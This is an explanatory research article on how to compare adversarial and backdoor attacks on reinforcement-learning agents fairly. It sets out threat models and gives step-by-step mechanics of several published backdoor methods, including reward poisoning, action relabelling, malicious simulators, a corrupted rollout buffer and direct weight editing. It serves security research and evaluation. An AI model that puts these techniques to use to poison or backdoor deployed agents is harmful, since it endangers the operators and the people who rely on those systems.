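# Comparing attacks on reinforcement-learning agents fairly when attackers, threat models and metrics differ

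## What is an attack on a learned agent, and what does a threat model specify?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it for board games, robots, power grids and driving. Since about 2017, security researchers have studied how an adversary can make such a program fail. They usually propose a new attack, test it alongside one or more earlier attacks, and report that theirs does better. The value of that comparison depends on what each attacker could see and change, how many resources each could use, and how the researchers measured success.

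### The agent and its task

The agent is the program that learns. At every step it receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network implements the policy.

A small driving simulation, the Farama Foundation's *Merge*, will serve as an example. The agent drives a car along a motorway while other cars come up a ramp, and it has to keep its speed up and still leave them room to join. It decides once per simulated second. Its observation lists the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and its actions are a handful of manoeuvres such as changing lane, speeding up or slowing down. The default settings give a collision a weight of −1, high speed 0.2, the right-hand lane 0.1 and a lane change −0.05, with a further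 penalty that concerns the speed of the merging cars. (*A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the mirror image, in which the learned controller drives the car on the ramp.)

An agent that cared only about the next reward would drive badly, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole episode. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition, in which a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives:

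G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose that γ is 0.9, an episode lasts ten decisions, and the reward is the sum of the weights for speed, lane and collision. A car that holds its speed in the right-hand lane earns 0.3 at each decision, for a return of about 1.95. A car that does the same but hits a merging vehicle at the sixth decision earns 0.3 five times and then −1, discounted by 0.9⁵, for a return of about 0.64. A third car drives slowly in the left-hand lane and gets a return of 0. Measured by return, the slow car did worse than the one that crashed, so an attack that causes slow driving would look stronger than an attack that causes collisions.

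### Four families of attack

Wu and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker disturbs the state, the action, the reward or the model. For judging comparisons, sorting them by when the attacker acts and through which channel is more useful. This gives four main families, although some attacks, such as tampering with an action after the agent has chosen it, fit none of them.

**An attacker can change the observations of a trained agent**, leaving the victim's policy as it is but feeding it slightly false data. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of this attack, in 2017, against policies from three different learning algorithms. Huang's team used the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether raising or lowering each number in the observation hurts the policy more, then shifts every number that way by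 the same small amount ε. Later attackers took several smaller steps, altered only a few numbers, or attacked only at the moments that mattered. On the motorway, such an attacker might shift the reported position of a car on the ramp so that the agent speeds up into a gap that does not exist.

An attacker can **play against the agent as an opponent**, leaving the agent's observations true. The attacker controls another participant and behaves in ways that the victim handles badly, usually after training its own policy to do so. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the victim's observations look natural because the attacker shapes them through behaviour and never edits the pixels. In the example, the attacker would drive one of the cars on the ramp. The physics of a car and perhaps the rules of the road limit what the attacker can do, and there is no obvious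 way to express those limits as an ε.

An attacker who can reach the training process can corrupt the rewards or data an agent learns from, without touching the finished agent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, describes a 2019 attack in which Ma and colleagues changed only the rewards in a set of stored records, leaving the states, actions and next states intact. Ma's team worked out the conditions under which an agent trained on those records adopts a policy the attacker chose. For example, someone who erased the collision penalty from enough of a self-driving car's motorway records would teach the car that collisions carry no penalty, and this would continue to affect its driving after the attacker lost access.

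**Implanting a backdoor.** The attacker again interferes during training, but with a more selective aim. The agent learns to take a chosen action, the target action, whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its observation, and to behave normally otherwise. For example, the trigger might be a car at an oddly exact distance and speed, and the target action might be to accelerate. Ordinary test drives would not reveal the backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear. The attacker must be able to tamper with training and later show the agent the trigger. A line of backdoor papers, from TrojDRL in 2019 to Daze in 2026, compares new attacks with earlier ones.

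### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants and what it can do. Security researchers have written them for reinforcement learning since at least *The Faults in Our π*s* (2018), and *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) sorts 86 studies by threat model. The headings used in threat models vary by author, but five are enough to describe an attacker.

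The *goal* is the outcome the attacker wants, which may be a lower return, a collision, a particular action, or a backdoor that works and stays hidden. *Knowledge* is what the attacker has learned about the victim beforehand, from nothing to every weight in the network. *Access* is what the attacker can read and what it can write, and knowledge implies neither permission. For example, Wang and colleagues describe ARB4WM, an attack that uses the victim's internal workings to calculate changes to its input images. The attacker changes only those images, not the network's weights.

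*Timing* is the stage at which the attacker acts and how much it has seen by then. An attacker who interferes during an episode must choose each change before knowing what comes next, whereas one who edits stored records can read the whole episode first. *Limits* cap the size of a change, the fraction of training steps altered, and the number of times the attacker may query the victim. BadWAM, another attack in Wang and colleagues' survey, by default runs the victim's model 17 times for each replanning step it attacks.

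Wang and colleagues themselves use six headings, most of which match these five. However, they list separately persistence (whether the effect survives retraining or a rollback) and adaptivity (whether the attacker can adjust to a defence). The five-part version puts persistence under timing, and adaptivity under knowledge and access.

Here are two invented attackers on the motorway car, with every part filled in.

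| Part | Sensor attacker | Training attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car speeds up at least once during a merge when it should give way | The car speeds up when the trigger appears and drives normally otherwise |
| Knowledge | Every weight of the policy network | The format of observations and rewards, nothing about the network |
| Read and write access | Reads each observation and rewrites it before it reaches the policy | Reads the training records, rewrites observations and rewards in some of them, and later places the trigger on the road |
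| Timing | After training, at each decision as the car drives | During training, then again when the trigger appears |
| Limits | No number in the observation moves by more than ε = 0.05 | The trigger goes into 1% of training steps (β = 0.01), and altered rewards stay within the environment's own range |

### Why 90% does not beat 60%

Suppose the sensor attacker reports 90% success and the training attacker 60%. These figures don't by themselves show that the sensor attack is the better method.

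However, the two figures count different events. The sensor attacker's 90% is the share of merges in which at least one of the ten decisions goes wrong, while the training attacker's 60% is the share of single decisions that go wrong when the trigger is in view. If the sensor attacker has the same independent chance p of success at each decision, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, so p is about 21% and the training attacker has the higher success rate per decision. Under the same assumption, and with the trigger visible throughout, the training attacker would also succeed in more than 99.9% of merges, compared with the sensor attacker's 90%. Independence is a crude assumption, because successive observations resemble one another. Without it, the published 90% implies only that the sensor attacker's average rate per decision is between 9% (one wrong decision in each successful merge) and 90% (all ten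 wrong). Since 60% falls inside that range, the reported figures alone don't show which attacker has the higher rate per decision.

Even if we measured both attacks by the number of steps they alter, they would still use different resources. In a training run of a million steps, a poisoning rate of 1% means 10,000 altered steps, all of them before the car goes on the road. The sensor attacker alters nothing in training and up to ten observations in every merge, so it needs at least a thousand merges to reach the same total, and it has to continue altering observations after that. Nobody has a way to convert one kind of alteration into the other. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that a poisoning fraction, a bound on pixel changes and a query budget restrict different resources, and that equal-looking values do not mean equal strength.

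Which attack a manufacturer should worry about depends mainly on what attackers can access. A manufacturer that trains its policy in-house on closed machines but sends sensor data over an exposed link should worry about the sensor attacker and can largely ignore the training attacker. The reverse is true for a manufacturer that buys a policy from an unknown supplier and seals its sensors. Without write access, an attacker's success rate falls to the rate at which the car makes the same errors unaided. Unlike the sensor attacker, the training attacker must also ensure that the car drives normally whenever the trigger is absent, which may reduce its success rate.

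A ranking becomes possible once the victim, the access, the limits and the counting are the same for both methods. Even then it may hold only for that victim. Mohan and colleagues ran three observation attacks against the same trained agents at the same values of ε, from 0 to 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each value. They scored each attack by the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the figure for the unattacked agent, so that 1 means no damage and a lower score means a stronger attack. One task was LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. The results for two of the attacks, without any defence, were these:

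| Victim's learning algorithm | One-step attack (FGSM) | Ten-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 |

The one-step attack is stronger against the DQN agent, but the ten-step attack is much stronger against the SAC agent. A paper that tested only one agent would have missed this reversal. Some of the reversal may come from the settings, though. For an agent that picks from a list of actions, such as DQN, the library caps the change to each number in the observation. For an agent with continuous actions, such as SAC, it caps the overall length of the change, so ε = 0.05 is a different budget for each agent. Also, unlike the one-step attack, the ten-step attack can reach its cap from an unaltered observation only if all its steps point the same way, because each step moves by ε/10 by default.

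Results also depend on the victim's policy. A third agent, trained with PPO, had learned LunarLander poorly, and its score rose under attack, to between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues suggest that small disturbances sometimes helped this weak policy, and they do not treat the increase as evidence of robustness. On a motorway task from the same software collection as *Merge*, none of the three attacks pushed any undefended agent below 0.969, and the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. A policy that ignored its observations would produce the same scores as this PPO agent, and testing attacks on such a policy would not show which attacks were better.

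### The missing standard

Published attacks are rarely as easy to compare as these three. Wu and colleagues surveyed work from 2021 to 2025 and concluded that the field still lacks a unified standard for assessing security and robustness under attack. They say most studies use task-specific settings and particular attack scenarios, without testing systematically across other environments and types of attack. Evaluations usually focus on performance and neglect safety constraints, how much computation a method needs and whether it runs in real time. Wu and colleagues think this limits fair comparison, especially of defences, and they call for a common framework covering both attacks and defences.

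This is a judgement from reading the literature. Wu and colleagues support it with one citation, to *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and do not count how many papers fall short. Mohan and colleagues agree and add that most researchers write their own code and evaluation procedure, with different attack settings, budgets, metrics and reporting practices. They are promoting a library as the remedy, so they may overstate the problem. Still, the complaint is years old, and *The Faults in Our π*s* reviewed evaluation metrics in 2018.

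Wang and colleagues argue that an attack claim is meaningful only under an explicit threat model and should name the deepest effect that the experiment demonstrated. Their scale of effects runs from a change inside the model, through changed predictions, a changed plan and a changed action, to a real safety consequence and finally to damage that persists after an update. Altering predicted images, for example, does not demonstrate control over the agent. They also give a fill-in-the-blank sentence for summarising any study. Its blanks cover the operating assumptions, the system version, the object or decision that the method changes, the metric and test distribution, and whether the deepest consequence is at the level of the model, the plan, the behaviour or the operation. They mark a claim as incomplete if any blank stays empty.

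For the sensor attacker, the sentence might read, "Under default simulated traffic and against one fixed version of the policy, changes of at most 0.05 to each observed number make the car speed up when it should give way, in at least one of ten decisions in 90% of test merges, with a changed action as the deepest consequence." Stated this way, the claim does not imply that the attack caused a crash. The training attacker's sentence would differ in nearly every blank, so few readers would compare the two percentages directly.

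The form has no separate blank for the attacker's knowledge or budget. An author has to fit both into the operating assumptions, so the sentence needs the threat model beside it. Even when two claims are complete, they may have no common scale. Wang and colleagues hold that budgets can't be compared until researchers align the permissions, the kind of change, the knowledge, the queries and the deployment conditions.

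## What can each backdoor attacker see and change?

The attacker's permissions differ widely across seven backdoor attacks from 2019 to 2026. One attacker changes rewards as the agent earns them, another rewrites the records of finished episodes, and another has no contact with training.

### Two places to interfere with training

Training usually alternates between collecting data and updating the policy network. The agent first acts in its environment while the program stores each observation, action and reward. The learning algorithm then uses this data to adjust the network so that actions with good results become more likely.

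*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) classifies attackers by which of these activities they interfere with. An inner-loop attacker works while the agent is acting. This attacker sees the current observation, must decide at once whether to insert the trigger, and can then watch the agent's action and set the reward. An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode is over, reads all of it, and edits the stored steps before the learning algorithm uses them.

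Hindsight helps because an action's value is the return the agent can expect after taking it, including all later rewards. To make the agent prefer the target action, an attacker has to make that action's value higher than that of every alternative.

### A target action that pays too little

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, where they introduce an attack called Q-Incept, illustrate the difficulty with a task that has only three states. The agent begins in Start and has two actions. The target action leads to Terminate, where the episode ends with no reward. The rival action leads to Prosper, where the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The first of these rewards arrives one step late, so with γ = 0.9 the rival action is worth

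0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

All the rewards in this environment lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker shows the trigger in Start and wants the agent to end the episode. An attacker who stays within that range can reward the target action with at most 1 and can't lower the rival action's immediate reward below 0. With γ = 0.9, the target action is then worth 1 and the rival 9, so an agent that learns properly will ignore the trigger. With γ = 0.99, the rival would be worth 99. The attack fails whenever γ is above 0.5, and agents with long tasks normally use a much higher γ.

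To succeed, the attacker must give the agent rewards outside the natural range, falsify the record of what the agent did, or change what happens after the agent acts.

### Paying a fixed price

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that learn Atari games from screen images. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps a trigger, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, in one corner of an observation. The attacker also sets the reward for that step to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other.

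Kiourti and colleagues describe two attackers who could plant a backdoor. The strong attacker is a company that trains the agent on the victim's behalf and can change observations, actions and rewards. The weak attacker supplies a tampered training environment, so it can change observations and rewards but can't override the agent's choice of action.

The strong attacker forces the target action on half of the triggered steps and some other action on the rest, so that the learning algorithm keeps reinforcing the target action. The algorithm in these experiments estimates how good each state is and reinforces an action only to the extent that the result exceeds that estimate. If every triggered step gave a reward of +1, the estimate would rise towards 1, and the target action's reward would barely exceed it. An even mixture of +1 and −1 keeps the estimate near 0 (leaving later rewards aside),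 so the target action's +1 stays well above it.

The main loop in TrojDRL's published pseudocode changes the reward only when the agent takes the target action, so it never assigns the −1. The text and the separate reward routine include both rewards. Anyone who rebuilt TrojDRL from the main loop alone would be testing a different attack.

In the three-state task, TrojDRL's altered rewards make the target action worth 1 and the rival −1 + 9 = 8. Later authors write these rewards as +c and −c and let the attacker choose c. For the target action to be worth more here, c would have to exceed 4.5, or 49.5 with γ = 0.99. Forcing actions doesn't lower that threshold. It makes the agent try the target action more often, but every attempt still ends the episode, and in the Q-Incept paper Rathbun and colleagues get the same two action values with and without forcing. Forcing can help only where the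 altered reward already makes the target action the better choice and the agent would otherwise rarely try it.

In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues kept the fixed rewards but inserted the trigger much more selectively. Their attacker first uses a simulator of the clean task to train a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action in each state. The attacker then computes an attack value for each state, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the target action. Suppose the target action is to accelerate. On an empty stretch of motorway, accelerating might be worth 1.9 and the best action 2.0, for an attack value of 0.1. With a car coming down the ramp, accelerating might be worth 0.6 and the best action 2.0, for an attack value of 1.4. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values so far and inserts the trigger only when the current one is in the top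 k per cent.

After training, BadRL's attacker also shows the trigger only in states with high attack values, whereas Kiourti and colleagues showed it at nearly every step when testing their agents. The attacker Cui and colleagues describe in BadRL must therefore be able to read the agent's state during deployment as well as place a trigger in it.

Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger. Each observation used in training produces a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the policy network's weights. The attacker adjusts the trigger so that the gradients from triggered observations share as much information as possible with those from clean ones. This is meant to make ordinary training strengthen the backdoor instead of making the agent forget it. To compute these gradients, the attacker needs a copy of the policy network or some other way to get gradients from it. Cui and colleagues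 also tested a version with a fixed, hand-made trigger, which needs no gradients, and a weak version that does not change actions.

### Cancelling the future

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed reward for the target action works in every task. For any reward c, there is a task in which another action is still worth more. Fixed rewards can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour, which makes the attack easier to notice. In one of their examples, the agent can take a fast or a slow route to a finish. Each extra step on the slow route is another chance to meet the trigger and collect the attacker's reward, and the slow route becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.99.

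Their solution is to make the payment depend on what comes next. In a triggered state, the reward becomes

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × (value of the next state)

The subtracted term cancels everything the agent will earn later. In the three-state task, Prosper is worth 10, so the rival action gets a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. The later rewards are still worth 9, so the total is 0. The target action leads to a state worth nothing, so its reward and its total are both 1. The target action now has the higher value, as it would for any γ.

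If a state's value drops from 9 to 0 or 1, the agent will learn to avoid the action that led to it. The attacker therefore also changes the reward of the preceding step to make up the difference, so that the values of ordinary states stay the same.

An inner-loop attacker would struggle to do either. At the triggered step, the later rewards don't exist yet and the preceding reward has already gone to the agent. SleeperNets is therefore an outer-loop attack. The attacker lets an episode finish, picks a random share β of its steps, and estimates each value by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. The attacker then writes the trigger and the new rewards into the record but leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

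Two settings control how aggressive the attack is. The setting c scales the reward for the target action, as in TrojDRL, and α sets how much of the future reward the attacker cancels. With α = 0, the attacker sets the reward at the triggered step to just +c or −c, but still acts with hindsight and corrects the step before.

### Rewriting the action

The obvious weakness of SleeperNets is the reward of −9. In an environment whose rewards run from 0 to 1, a monitor could catch it without false alarms by flagging every reward outside that range. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed interval. Clipping to the 0-to-1 range would turn the −9 into 0 and make the rival action worth 9 again.

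In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues require the attacker to keep every altered reward between the lowest and highest rewards the environment itself produces. They say that earlier backdoor attacks ignored this bound. Kiourti and colleagues, however, had told their attacker to stay within the normal range. They scale rewards to lie between −1 and 1, and their attacker's rewards stay within those limits. But the normal range depends on the game. Rathbun and colleagues give it as 0 to 1 for the Atari game Q*bert, where a reward of −1 breaks the bound.

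Q-Incept gets around the limit by falsifying actions. Suppose the agent was in Start with no trigger in view, took the rival action and went on to Prosper. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces the stored action with the target action and raises the reward to 1. In the altered record, the agent saw the trigger, took the target action and reached Prosper. An agent that learns from such records will value the target action at 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the rival, even though every reward stays within its natural range. Unlike TrojDRL's forced actions, the false action is never carried out, because the environment has already responded to the real one.

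The attacker needs to know which actions turned out well, and learns this from the victim's own data. While the agent trains, the attacker trains a separate Q-network on the same stored steps and scores each step by how much better or worse the action was than the agent's average choice. Steps with large scores in either direction are the most likely candidates for editing:

- If the action was better than average, the attacker substitutes the target action and pays the highest reward seen so far.
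- If the action was worse than average and was not the target action, the attacker leaves it in place, adds the trigger and pays the lowest reward seen so far. Ignoring the trigger then looks costly.

As in SleeperNets, the attacker also corrects the preceding reward, this time within the bound. When Rathbun and colleagues removed the substitution in CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence task, the attack's success rate fell from about 93% to below 5%. This is good evidence that the edited actions account for most of the attack's success, at least in that task.

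The SleeperNets paper, written by the same three researchers a year earlier, argued that a backdoor attacker doesn't need to tamper with actions, and that doing so requires a stronger threat model. That was true for an attacker who could write any reward, but under the reward bound, the attacker in the three-state task has to tamper with actions or with what follows them.

### Changing what happens next

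In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the attacker no access to rewards. Their attacker develops a simulator and releases it for others to use. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo accept an action and return the next state, while the victim's own program computes the reward. The developer of a malicious simulator therefore can't read or change rewards, and also doesn't know what task the victim will set. Kiourti and colleagues had considered a tampered environment in 2019, but theirs also supplied the rewards.

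The attack, called Daze, works at each step as the episode runs:

1. Most of the time, the simulator behaves normally. With probability β, it adds the trigger to the observation that it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator skips the step. It returns the same situation without the trigger, and the agent chooses again as though nothing had happened.
3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator discards the action and carries out random ones for a number of steps. During this time it marks the observations with some distinctive disturbance, such as noise. Then the agent regains control.

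Random driving usually goes badly, so an agent that ignores the trigger tends to get less reward. The victim's program records the lower reward accurately, and no one has altered it.

Daze also solves the three-state task. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator picks one of the two actions at random. The agent ends up in Prosper half the time, so ignoring the trigger is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. If the agent takes the target action, it returns to Start one step later, where it sees no trigger and can take the rival action. This is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if the skipped step gives no reward. The agent therefore learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger, and that action ends the episode only after deployment.

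When actions are continuous quantities such as motor commands, we can't expect an agent to hit the target exactly. The simulator therefore measures how far the action was from the target and imposes more random steps for larger errors. In the MuJoCo experiments, the number of random steps was 8 times the error, so an error of 0.5 led to four random steps.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that Daze works if random actions are never part of an optimal policy. Few tasks worth training an agent for violate this assumption. They also argue that the attack can still work in some exceptions, such as when two routes are equally long, because the agent will probably later reach a state where random actions hurt its performance.

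### Attackers who are absent during training

An attacker doesn't have to be present while the victim trains. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) proposes two attacks on the software and files that developers download from others.

The first, TrojanentRL, targets the rollout buffer, the component that holds the agent's recent steps until the learning algorithm uses them. Developers usually take this component from a public library and seldom read its code. The attacker publishes a version that recognises a white pixel in the corner of the image and alters observations and rewards to build the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues compare the result to TrojDRL's weak attack. The main difference is that a victim who retrains the agent from scratch will get the backdoor again unless they also replace the buffer.

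InfrectroRL edits a policy network's weights only after training has finished. The attacker might download a popular model, alter it, and upload it again under a similar name. The attacker needs no training data, and Vyas and colleagues report that the attack takes minutes on a graphics processor, compared with hours or days for attacks that involve training.

The attacker chooses one neuron in the network's first layer to act as a switch. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. The attacker sets the switch's weights for all pixels outside the trigger area to zero. The attacker makes each trigger pixel as bright as possible if its weight is positive and as dark as possible if its weight is negative.

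For example, a trigger might use two pixels with weights 2 and −3, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The best trigger sets the first pixel to 1 and the second to 0, for a sum of 2. If the attacker sets the constant to −1.9, the trigger produces a total of 0.1 and the switch turns on. Other inputs turn it on only if they are very close to the trigger. The first pixel must be above 0.95 if the second is 0, and the second must be below about 0.03 if the first is 1.

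The attacker then picks one neuron in each later layer to pass on and amplify the signal. In the last layer, the signal raises the target action's output and suppresses the others. On clean inputs the switch is off, so the network behaves as if these neurons had been removed. For networks with a single hidden layer, Vyas and colleagues derive a limit on how much return the agent can lose this way. The limit is looser when the neurons originally had large weights, so the edit is safest for the attacker when the network hardly used them.

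### The permissions side by side

The table lists what each attacker needs to implant the backdoor, according to the published algorithms and descriptions. All of these attackers must also present the trigger to the agent after deployment.

| Attack | Read access | Write access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Observations | Observations, actions, rewards | At each step, as the episode runs |
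| TrojDRL, weak | Observations, actions | Observations, rewards | At each step, as the episode runs |
| BadRL | Observations, actions (weak version); a simulator of the clean task; the policy's gradients, if the attacker tunes the trigger | Observations, rewards; also actions in the strong version | Practice in the simulator first, then at each step |
| SleeperNets | Whole episodes, including rewards | Stored observations and rewards | After an episode, before the policy update |
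| Q-Incept | Whole episodes, including rewards | Stored observations, actions and rewards, within the reward bound | After an episode, before the policy update |
| Daze | Simulator states, actions | Returned observations, and the actions that the simulator carries out | At each step, as the episode runs |
| TrojanentRL | Contents of the rollout buffer | Observations, rewards | Planted before training, active throughout |
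| InfrectroRL | The policy's weights | The policy's weights | Once, after training |

The table supports only a partial order of attackers by strength, so some pairs can't be ranked. One attacker is clearly at least as strong as another if it can do everything the other can. By this test, TrojDRL's strong attacker ranks above its weak one. Leaving aside the size of the rewards they set, BadRL's strong attacker ranks above both because it has the same write access plus a simulator and gradients.

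Most other pairs can't be ranked this way. The Daze attacker has no access to rewards, which the SleeperNets attacker can read and write, but it controls what happens after the agent acts. The SleeperNets attacker can falsify the record of a drive but can't make the simulated car swerve at random. InfrectroRL's attacker has no access to training but can edit the weights directly, which none of the training-time attackers can do. Even SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which share authors and timing, can't be ranked, because the Q-Incept attacker can edit actions while the SleeperNets attacker can write rewards of any size.

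Researchers nevertheless often describe their own attacker as the weaker one. Rathbun and colleagues call Daze's threat model more restricted than those of earlier attacks, and Vyas and colleagues say that both of their attacks need much lower privileges. These may be reasonable claims about how easily someone could obtain the access, but then researchers need to argue for them with a particular kind of victim in mind. A robotics company that writes its own simulator is safe from Daze but could still install a corrupted buffer. Retraining every downloaded policy from scratch will erase InfrectroRL's edits, but it will reproduce a TrojanentRL backdoor if the buffer is corrupted, or a Daze backdoor if the simulator is.

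For TrojanentRL, the claim also mixes up the access an attacker needs to get in with the power the attacker has afterwards. Planting code in a public library may well be easier than breaking into a company's training server. But once the code is running, it sits where the agent's observations, actions and rewards are stored, and can edit much the same data as an outer-loop attacker.

### Disputed labels

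Authors often summarise what each attacker can access in a table with one row per attack, but these tables contradict one another. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues include a column for access to a formal model of the victim's environment, including its dynamics (the rules by which one state leads to the next). They mark this access as necessary for BadRL and leave it blank for SleeperNets. Vyas and colleagues mark knowledge of the transition function, another name for the dynamics, for BadRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept.

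The algorithms support leaving the entry blank, because neither attacker has to know in advance how the environment will respond to an action. SleeperNets estimates values from rewards in the finished episode, and Q-Incept learns them from the agent's stored steps. The mark in the *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* table may come from the heading of the SleeperNets algorithm, which lists the clean environment among the inputs, or from the proofs, which use exact values that the attacker can only estimate in practice. A reader who relied on that table would overestimate what these two attackers need, and therefore the advantage of the paper's new attacks.

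The same table marks TrojanentRL as modifying actions, but Vyas and colleagues write in the text that the attack perturbs rewards instead of directly altering actions. The two could be consistent if the mark refers to the agent's eventual behaviour, but then every backdoor attack should have it, and SleeperNets doesn't.

Whether BadRL is a black-box attack depends partly on what the term means. Cui and colleagues call it black-box because the attacker knows neither the victim's learning algorithm nor the clean environment, but they assume that the attacker can use a simulator of that environment for as long as necessary. Their example is an attacker who collects driving data with their own car in areas similar to those where the victim drives. Rathbun and colleagues count this assumption as full access to the victim's environment, and consider it unlikely when the environment is proprietary.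 They also point out that tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of black-box. An attacker who only has data from similar roads has less than full access, but Cui and colleagues' assumption of accurate value estimates then becomes doubtful.

The most consequential disagreement is over whether outer-loop attacks need more access than inner-loop attacks. In the 2024 SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that both require the same level of access to training, and they repeated this in the Q-Incept paper. In the 2026 Daze paper, which all three SleeperNets authors co-wrote, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that the outer-loop approach needs a more pervasive attacker, often with malware on the victim's machine that can access its working memory.

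Each statement favors the attack that its paper introduces. If access is equal, SleeperNets beats inner-loop attacks with no added privilege, and if it is unequal, Daze achieves its results with less access. Both statements can be true because the papers assume different starting access. The 2024 paper assumes that the attacker has already broken into the computer on which the agent trains. Such an attacker may find it as easy to edit a finished episode as to intercept a single step. The 2026 paper starts with an attacker outside that computer and considers the minimum access each attack needs. A malicious simulator can carry out an inner-loop attack without any break-in, but it cannot go back and edit the victim's stored steps.

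The later statement is the better guide when one of the attacks works through the environment. TrojDRL's weak version is one such attack, since Kiourti and colleagues designed it for an attacker who supplies the environment and may have no presence on the victim's machine. If SleeperNets outperforms it, part of the margin may come from hindsight that the weaker attacker could not have had. TrojanentRL also complicates the 2026 statement, because its corrupted rollout buffer is installed voluntarily by the victim and can edit stored steps without a separate break-in.

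## Should the earlier attack be run as published, weakened or strengthened?

Attackers rarely have the same permissions, so researchers who test a new attack against an older one have to decide which version of the older one to run. They can run it as published, weaken it by removing permissions that the new attacker lacks, or strengthen it by adding permissions or adapting it to new conditions. The right choice depends on what they want to claim.

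### Three claims and the baselines they need

Suppose an older backdoor attack on the motorway car changes observations, rewards and actions, and the car then accelerates in 80% of triggered states. If the same attack can't change actions, the rate falls to 50%. With a new attack that never changes actions, the rate is 70%.

A paper might claim that the new attack is a better method for the same attacker. To test this, researchers have to give both attacks the same access, which here means running the old attack without action changes. The new attack then outperforms the old one by 70% to 50%, so the claim holds.

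The researchers might instead claim that a weaker attacker can do just as well because attackers don't need to change actions. To test that claim, they have to run the old attack at full strength, and the new one then loses by 70% to 80%. Beating the weakened version wouldn't support the claim, because the weakening removed the old attacker's permission to change actions, and the claim is about whether that permission matters. Full strength means the best result the old attacker can get using all its permissions. An attacker who may change actions can always choose not to, so researchers should try each published variant and report the best.

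Some papers claim to introduce a new kind of attacker, so there is no earlier attack to adjust, and the useful baselines are simple attacks with the same access. For a backdoor attack, researchers can show the trigger to an agent that was never attacked, since it may take the target action fairly often anyway. They can also let an attacker use its access at random, or remove one component of the new attack at a time. If random tampering does nearly as well as the new attack, the access is dangerous but the method adds little.

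### SleeperNets and its weakened rivals

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues ran weakened versions of both earlier attacks. TrojDRL-W leaves out TrojDRL's forced actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger in place of BadRL's tuned one.

They give their reasons in an appendix. Both versions of TrojDRL change observations and rewards in the same way, so leaving out forced actions allows a more direct comparison between fixed rewards and rewards that cancel out future returns. They also believe that changing actions makes an attack easier to detect and has no theoretical benefit. Tuning BadRL's trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network, and any backdoor attack could use a tuned trigger. They considered tuning the trigger for all the attacks but wanted to show that an attacker with limited access can succeed with a simple one.

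These are good reasons if the aim is to compare methods. SleeperNets averaged 100% success on each of six tasks, over three seeds per task. TrojDRL-W ranged from 57.2% on Highway Merge, the motorway task, to 99.8% on the Atari game Breakout. BadRL-M scored 0.2% and 99.3% on the same two tasks.

The weakening didn't make access equal, however. SleeperNets edits episodes after they finish, while TrojDRL-W has to act during them. BadRL-M still has its simulator of the clean task, which SleeperNets doesn't have.

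An ablation by Rathbun and colleagues indicates how much hindsight matters. They set α to 0, so that SleeperNets used fixed rewards like TrojDRL's and kept only its hindsight. On Highway Merge, with c = 40 and the same poisoning budget, this version still reached 100%, against 57.2% for TrojDRL-W. Even with c = 20, it reached 98.9%. In five of the six tasks, at least one value of c gave 100% without any cancelling.

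Car Racing was the exception. SleeperNets reached only 22.3% there at c = 10 with no cancelling, and 100% with full cancelling. TrojDRL-W averaged 73.0% at the same c, but its agents' return without the trigger fell to 26.6% of normal.

The claimed improvement, using rewards that cancel out future returns, was essential in one task, while hindsight was enough in the others. SleeperNets is therefore the better method for an attacker who has broken into the training machine, but the comparison doesn't show which method an attacker who only supplies a tampered environment should use.

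The experiment also doesn't show how SleeperNets compares with TrojDRL's strong version or with the complete BadRL. This doesn't much weaken the claim that attackers don't need to change actions, because SleeperNets scored 100% and a stronger baseline could only have tied with it on success rate. Forced actions might still have narrowed SleeperNets' 43-point lead on Highway Merge, but these runs don't show by how much.

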